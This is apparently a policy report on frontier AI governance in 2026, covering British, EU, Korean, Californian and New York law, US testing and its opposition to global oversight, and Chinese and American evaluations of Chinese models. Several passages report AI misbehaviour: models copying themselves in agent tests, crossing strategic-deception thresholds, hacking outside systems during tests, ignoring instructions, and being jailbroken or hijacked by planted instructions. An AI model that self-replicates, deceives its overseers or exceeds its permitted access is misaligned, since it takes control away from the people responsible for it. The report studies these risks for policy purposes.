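The mixed messages go back some months. After the Hugging Face incident, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to ask the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Writing to Byrne later that month, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that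 could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should address.

### Korea, California and New York

Other legislatures have moved faster, though most of their laws ask less of developers than the EU's does.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
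| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, with further conditions | No fixed deadline | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

South Korea's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines, and the fines are trivial for a large company.

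California's law has applied since January 2026. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, which partly closes the fourth British gap. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

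New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and agreed amendments that brought it close to the Californian text. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's financial regulator is to oversee it.

Several of these terms come from earlier agreements. The safety frameworks resemble those that companies promised in Seoul in 2024, so a voluntary practice has become compulsory in California. Both the Californian law and the EU Code cover weapons, hacking and loss of control. The figure of 10²⁶ operations appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and is still used, although President Trump revoked the order. Measured by computing operations, Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵, is covered in the EU but not in South Korea or California.

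The biggest difference is who can check what companies do. California can penalise a company for breaking its own published framework, but the law creates no state body that tests models. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that how California implements the law will matter for AI governance around the world. That seems likely, since most leading American developers are based there. At the federal level, the White House Accord of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments.

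### Would a law measure the wrong thing?

Opponents of legislation can point out that any fixed test would have aged badly. The best models now solve most of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, so a law that had made those puzzles the standard would already need replacing. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a company that must pass a known test has an incentive to train its models for it.

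The compute threshold has a similar problem. It counts only the compute used in training, but a model can also do more when it is allowed to generate more text while answering. Better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations may therefore miss a capable small model and cover a large, harmless one. Legislators use it anyway because a developer can estimate compute before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

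The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) records continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A legislature that settles these questions too early may direct testers towards the risks that worried people at the time of the vote.

Supporters reply that a law need not contain any tests. The EU requires developers to use state-of-the-art methods and leaves the details to a code that is easier to revise. The Commission can move the threshold, and California requires officials to review its definitions every year. This answers most of the objection, but if the law only requires companies to write a framework and follow it, officials end up checking whether a company followed its own document. To check anything else, they need access to the model and enough staff to test it.

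Supporters also point out that Britain depends on voluntary access, which can end at any time, as the untested release of Mythos 5.1 and the American restrictions of June 2026 showed.

Reynolds draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence, since a company that dislikes a British law could leave Britain out of its next release. There is little evidence for this. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain's rate was well over half the EU's, even though Britain had no AI law of its own. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference, it affected about one release in 25. But Britain is a smaller market, and companies might give up on it more readily than on the EU.

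The objections apply more to some of the committee's proposals than to others. A duty to report incidents requires no benchmark, and companies already have to prepare such reports for California and the EU, so Britain would risk little by asking for copies. A right to test models before release is harder to obtain from foreign companies, which can stay out of the British market. A power to stop a model is the hardest to use. Peers asked in September for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, but Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports the objection that Britain would still rely on foreign technology. British officials could order a company to stop serving a model to British customers, but they could not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

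## Why does the United States test frontier models but oppose global oversight?

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and, in the same chapter, directs American diplomats to counter Chinese influence and burdensome regulation in international bodies.

America's AI Action Plan calls for testing frontier models for national defence. It says the most powerful models may soon help with cyber-attacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American companies lead in AI, it argues, the risks in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. If CAISI finds that a new American model can break into a power company's network, officials learn roughly what a hostile government will be able to do some months later. They can run that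 test without any other country's agreement, and they have reasons to keep the result secret.

### The case against international bodies

In the plan, officials complained that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and others had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas" that did not fit American values. They added that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance through these efforts. They feared that a rival could help write rules that American companies would have to follow.

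Michael Kratsios heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and led the American delegation in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he argued that a focus on "speculative risks" holds back competition, protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, whose promise he said the world had left unrealised for decades. He warned that obsessions with risk become excuses for centralisation and "increase the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical control". He also said that governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people.

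The worry about control extends to speech. The plan recommends that the federal government buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias", and that NIST delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk. If an international body lists misinformation as a risk, an official with this worry would see that as a step toward deciding what models may tell people.

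Kratsios accepted that the public will not trust AI without safeguards, and he favoured rules for particular uses and industries. Medical regulators would deal with a diagnostic model, for example, and aviation officials with a drone. This approach suits most uses of AI, but it works less well for a frontier model's hacking ability, which exists before anyone has chosen a use for the model and threatens banks, hospitals and power companies alike.

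### From the Action Plan to Shenzhen

The administration has opposed global oversight of AI in several forums. Axios (2025) reported that Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, an "ideological fixation", although other countries had repeatedly raised it. The United States told the UN's disarmament committee in 2025 that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive".

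Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi. Common Dreams reported that the United States would apparently stay out of the summit's declaration, but the United States signed it.

President Trump held the same position in the autumn of 2026, after several American companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) reports that in September he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". When he met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

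American officials accept some international cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyber-attacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) also quotes him acknowledging that the administration had not yet decided how to do this.

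The United States even supports binding international controls when it writes them. The Action Plan calls on allies to adopt American export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. If allies supply the restricted goods themselves, it says, the United States should consider secondary tariffs or a rule that extends its controls to foreign products made with American technology. The plan also expresses hope that other countries will adopt checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. The United States therefore objects less to international restraint in general than to restraint that other governments help design and that falls on American companies.

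### Early access, by invitation

The US government first obtained access to frontier models through NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which covered each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for making the test results public.

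On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a broader order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure operators. The developer may also work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

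The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, saw three ways the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The scheme also concentrates on hacking, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers might not be covered.

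The order also shifted American testing towards the security agencies. The Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects critical infrastructure lead the work, while the Commerce Department, through NIST, is only a consultant. This may produce better tests, since the NSA knows a lot about hacking. But because the process is classified, allied governments will see only what Washington chooses to show them, and other governments will probably see nothing.

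Ten days after signing the order, the administration restricted Anthropic's most advanced models on national security grounds, which alarmed G7 leaders at Évian. Developers now know that if they decline the voluntary review, the government can still keep their models from customers.

| Measure | What the government wants from companies | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Access to major models before and after release | No |
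| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access to models that are very good at hacking | No |
| Action against Anthropic, June 2026 | Suspension of access to its most advanced models | Yes |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | No |

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the administration's main response to the summer's incidents. Six executives signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, did not sign it.

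The accord's name is misleading. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also asked Congress to write it into law. Foreign officials could therefore misread the accord, which covers the models that companies are training and selling now.

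Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop it from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
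3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of these people.

Large companies already organise their financial controls this way, and an outside auditor may notice problems that a company's own staff have missed or prefer not to mention. But the auditor reports to the company's board, not to CAISI or the public, and the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts this approach with the fines that the same companies could face in the EU.

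The White House has since set deadlines. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start work. That month gives the auditors time to learn how each company operates, but audits that outsiders could compare across companies cannot begin before February.

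### The G20 under American presidency

The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026 and has used it to promote its view abroad. Before innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, calls the argument procedural because other governments could keep their own opinion of the dangers as long as they built no institution that could write rules about them. Canada signalled before the meeting that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

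The ministers agreed on a statement the next day. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling it "a historic moment of unity". He told reporters that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). His count may be imprecise, because the statement is only from the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and the G20 has 21 members.

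In the statement, G20 ministers covered innovation policy, AI in public services, workers' skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. They wanted AI to be "secure and trustworthy", and agreed that consumers will decide through competition which models suit them best. They did not mention frontier models, loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or pre-release testing by governments. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage on using AI to compare products' test data for international trade. The ministers came closest to the work of AISI or CAISI when they encouraged "measurement science for AI".

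Yet the ministers did not include Washington's request in their text. They called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", but also allowed for "engagement in international discussions" and did not promise to avoid new institutions. A government could sign the text and still support the UN's scientific panel or Britain's proposed Manchester Compact.

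The ministers also endorsed a longer set of recommendations, G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The principles recommend that governments apply each industry's existing rules where they can, and write new ones only for "novel considerations" that existing law cannot adequately address. Kratsios gave the example of delivery drones, which the old aviation rules did not fit. A European official could use the same principle to defend the EU's duties on frontier models, since no earlier law dealt with software that might deceive its developers or copy itself without permission. The principles also recommend considering what people lose when regulation delays a technology, but include no equivalent advice about what people lose in a catastrophe.

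Other parts of the G20 were more concerned, at least about AI's threat to the financial system. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, told G20 finance ministers that week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that the ministers supported investment in AI but stressed the need to manage the financial risks.

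G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' essays, lists three themes: economic growth through "smart regulation and fair trade", affordable energy, and innovation, which includes "supporting super intelligence". Safety is not a theme, but the leaders may raise it. In his essay, Xi calls for "just, equitable" AI governance, and Burnham writes about AI, climate and his own G20 agenda for 2027.

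### Does the refusal cost Washington influence?

Gold argues that the White House and its allies are isolated in insisting that AI must accelerate without governments setting ground rules. The UN vote on the scientific panel's members, which the United States lost heavily, supports this. American officials can reply that nearly every major government then signed texts in New Delhi and Chapel Hill that suited the United States. Both points are accurate. Other governments will accept American wording in a non-binding text to keep the United States in the talks, but they are still building the bodies it dislikes.

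A second criticism comes from people who share the administration's concern about China. An article in War on the Rocks warns that if Beijing's approach to governance spreads, Chinese companies will find it easier to export their models and American companies will face higher costs. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* calls the administration's attitude to international bodies often inconsistent and arguably hostile, but notes that the Action Plan recommends using America's position in them to promote its own approach. This is a serious problem for the policy, because American diplomats will struggle to shape the UN panel's work after voting against its members.

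The administration says it can set standards by selling the best technology. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the "gold standard in AI is made in America", and offered loans, technical volunteers and complete systems that buyers would own: "They build it; it's yours." Hospital networks that run on American models tend to adopt American technical habits. But four months after the summit, the government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Buyers now have reason to doubt that an American system is entirely theirs, and some may look for a Chinese model that they can download and keep.

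Critics also ask what happens in an emergency. Axios warned in 2025 that the United States might not be part of any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster. The United States replies that trusted governments can manage without one. The NSA's private warning to Britain about weak cryptography offers some evidence for this view. But private warnings would work badly for a flaw in software that every country uses, because attackers would target the countries that had not been warned.

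UN officials think Washington is objecting to something that does not exist. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports a reply from Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that the UN is not taking over the regulation of AI. He is right, since neither the scientific panel nor the Global Dialogue can order a company to do anything. The administration's worry is more reasonable if it is that voluntary texts can later become binding, as happened when California made safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul compulsory.

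### The argument inside the United States

Amodei, whom Basu calls the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies that signed it were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left room for both views by accepting that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, relying on companies to act on their own warnings has already failed at least once.

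Another dispute is about secrecy. On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), has signatories ranging from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some details, but argued that the government was gaining power to deny the public access to models under rules the public could not read. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Kratsios had made a similar complaint in New Delhi about safety rules that entrench incumbents.

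The states have gone further than Washington, most notably California and New York with their laws on frontier developers. The Action Plan proposed limiting federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules, while promising not to interfere with "prudent laws". Republicans in Congress had earlier tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The administration now wants Congress to pass a single national framework, but its proposal (White House, 2026) is not law.

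Members of Congress have proposed more demanding measures. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 civil rights bill, mainly about discrimination, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. It also cites a 2026 discussion draft, mainly about security, that covers transparency and security testing for frontier models. The two bills that British committees want are divided in much the same way.

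The elections of November 2026 made such laws more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, although AI probably decided few races other than local ones.

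Trump can veto any bill, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. The new majority will find it easier to demand information than to pass laws. Its committees could call CAISI's staff to testify, ask for the confidential framework and question the companies' new auditors, and other governments could read whatever the committees publish. Congress has much less power over diplomacy and cannot make the president endorse the International AI Safety Report or support the UN panel. The United States could therefore adopt stricter rules at home while still opposing them abroad.

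## How does China assess frontier AI risk, and which findings are in dispute?

China has no single counterpart to Britain's AISI or America's CAISI. Regulators, a standards committee, state-backed laboratories and universities all test AI models for different purposes. Most of what foreign governments know about the dangers of Chinese models comes from tests run by the government of the United States, China's main rival in AI.

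### Who does the testing in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has the strongest legal powers. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. China can therefore keep a chatbot off its domestic market, which Britain cannot do. TC260, the committee behind China's AI safety governance framework, set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A company needs a set of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The listed risks mostly concern content, from breaches of "core socialist values" to discrimination, so a model could pass these tests and still be very capable of hacking into banks.

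Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs tests closer to AISI's. In July 2025 it published a risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, and American ones, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, against these lines.

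| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication; strategic deception | Most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |

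The laboratory also looked at whether AI agents collude. It found that no model had crossed a red line on any risk. Several Western companies reached a similar conclusion about biology that year. The hacking result is badly out of date because the laboratory tested models much weaker than those of 2026.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had reached a more alarming conclusion seven months earlier, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024). They ran two freely downloadable models in agent software to test whether each could start a separate working copy of itself. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The two Chinese teams drew the line in different places, so their findings may not contradict each other. Fudan's team counted any successful copy as crossing it, whereas AISI treats copying as only one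 of several steps.

The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. It began work in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, and links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. In a 2025 account of its origins for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that it was set up mainly to speak for China abroad, not to test models at home. It does not belong to the ten-member international network. Foreign institutes that want to compare results with China can contact the association, but its responses do not necessarily have the Chinese government's backing.

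### How official language has changed

| Text | What it says | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Governance framework, September 2024 | AI might in future copy itself and try to seize control from people | Guidance from a standards committee, without penalties |
| Governance framework 2.0, September 2025 | Preventing loss of control is a guiding principle | The same |
| Planning agency's statement, 3 November 2026 | China will speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems | A statement of government plans; only the legislature can pass a law |
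| Essay in Qiushi, November 2026 | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints | A signal of Communist Party thinking that binds no company |

Chinese officials have written about loss of control since at least 2024. The first framework placed it near the end of a long list, among ethical risks, and the second made preventing it a principle. The main change in 2026 was that Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, described the danger as having already begun to appear. Its essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

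The planning agency promised standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). This promise is milder but could matter more to companies. The standards could cover development and testing as well as use. Chinese regulators often write voluntary standards into later rules, so developers have reason to take them seriously before any law exists. But the agency did not list the tests a frontier model would have to pass.

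### What CAISI found in Chinese models

The American centre has published evaluations of at least six Chinese releases or families of models since September 2025. The table shows the hacking results for five of them.

| Chinese model and date of the report | American models in the comparison | Result on hacking tests | Overall conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best American model solved over 20% more tasks | Behind in performance, cost and security |
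| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 40% on Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 | Best Chinese model so far, but a modest improvement |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 71% for GPT-5.5 | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview | Similar to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier |
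| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Unnamed leading models | 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% | Significantly behind in hacking |

The first evaluation was the most political. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, for example by sending phishing emails in a simulation.

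CAISI also checks whether models repeat the Chinese government's views. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An official who tested the model only in English or Spanish would largely miss this.

Later reports are drier and often give the Chinese developers credit. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, although its report seven months earlier had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than an American equivalent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called that model probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release. CAISI tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks on it, picked the best for each scenario, and never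 succeeded.

People may also keep citing a test result after newer models have replaced the one tested. In June 2026, *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited the "12 times" figure as evidence of a national security threat from Chinese AI, though the figure came from a DeepSeek model from May 2025. A month later, CAISI found that a newer Chinese model was much harder to hijack, though still easier than closed American models when testers designed attacks specifically for it.

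### Where "eight months behind" comes from

CAISI combines its benchmarks with item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model *i* gets an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty score δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

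CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for an older American model with a similar score. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

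DeepSeek's own technical report gives a very different picture. Its figures put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Nobody needs to have lied for both estimates to be possible. On science and mathematics, CAISI's own scores for V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are nearly the same, and DeepSeek's model is slightly ahead on four of the five tests. It falls behind on all four of the others:

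| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 44% | 60% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software, public) | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% |

In this evaluation, CAISI gave five subjects equal weight but tested abstract reasoning and hacking with one benchmark each, and it estimated the hacking score from only some of the tasks. A tester who gave more weight to science would have reported a smaller gap. In CAISI's favour, its staff chose the benchmarks before seeing the results, and they reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. Low scores on private tests may mean that a developer trained its model, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests, or equally that the private tests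 measure different skills.

The gap with Kimi K3 was clearer. Shortly before the official test, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular ranking of text models. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 gained full control of the targeted software in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. That difference is far too large to be chance. On AISI's simulated company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the American models, and finished once in ten attempts.

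Even one success matters, because the first model to complete that network had done so only three months earlier. But the comparison has limits. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models were unnamed. The testers could run only some of their tests on K3, so its overall hacking score came from a single benchmark.

### Replies and criticism

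Chinese developers have answered these evaluations mostly with their own test results. The two sides' scores are often hard to compare. Z.ai explains in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model it released in August 2026, that it ran ExploitBench inside Anthropic's coding software and counted an ability if the model showed it in any of three versions of a task. CAISI rebuilt the benchmark with different software. A difference between their scores may come from these choices rather than from dishonesty.

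Eric Hartford, a developer who publishes modified versions of open models, argued in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models and had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a foreign threat. He is right that poor resistance to jailbreaks is different from sabotage. But CAISI's comparison included an open American model, gpt-oss, which partly answers the complaint that it compared unlike models.

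The tests of safeguards have a related problem. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' filters switched on. The downloaded model doesn't include any filters that Z.ai may run on its online service, and CAISI acknowledges that testing that service could have given different results. The comparison is therefore unfair to Z.ai for a company choosing between two online services, but it is the right one for an official worried about criminals, because a criminal would download the model and could then remove its built-in refusals.

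### The argument over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

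Some of the public evidence comes from AI companies. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Records like these can show that somebody collected the answers, but not how much the answers improved a Chinese model, and outsiders cannot check the records.

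The Chinese response has been partly to deny distillation and partly to defend it. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in 2025, the company told the journal's reviewers that the model had not learned by copying OpenAI's examples of reasoning, though its training data from the web might have included text written by AI. In talks with the United States in July 2026, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters described those talks in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) and also found disagreement about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. One American official saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

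In Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) took a stronger view in a joint report published on 20 November, concluding that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The committee also blames American firms for helping to supply the training data, and admits that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. It compares the Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked.

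The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that distillation explains K3's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because American companies block many requests for help with attacks, so a developer that trains on their models' answers would get fewer examples of hacking than of ordinary programming. But less than a month after K3, Z.ai released a model that was much better at hacking. Z.ai either developed the skill itself or found a way past the filters, and the public evidence does not show which.

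If Chinese progress depends mostly on distillation, American companies could slow it by policing customer accounts. If it does not, stricter policing would give Washington false confidence about how long its lead will last.

### What a neutral reader can accept

GLM-5.3 is the best case for working this out because testers with different interests examined it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the downloadable version for two weeks to strengthen its controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

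| Tester | Interest in the result | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September | American government | The open-weight model most capable of hacking |
| Anthropic, September | Commercial rival | Can build complete attacks by itself; simple tricks beat its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time |
| Irregular, October | Private security company | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | American ally | Over twice its predecessor's ability to write attack code |

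All four agree that GLM-5.3 is unusually good at hacking. Its developer says the same, which benefits the company but also invites restrictions. A neutral reader can accept that finding. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that Irregular had never recorded a stronger result from an openly available model, and that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the Japanese institute published a detailed report as well as a short note, so other governments can check its work.

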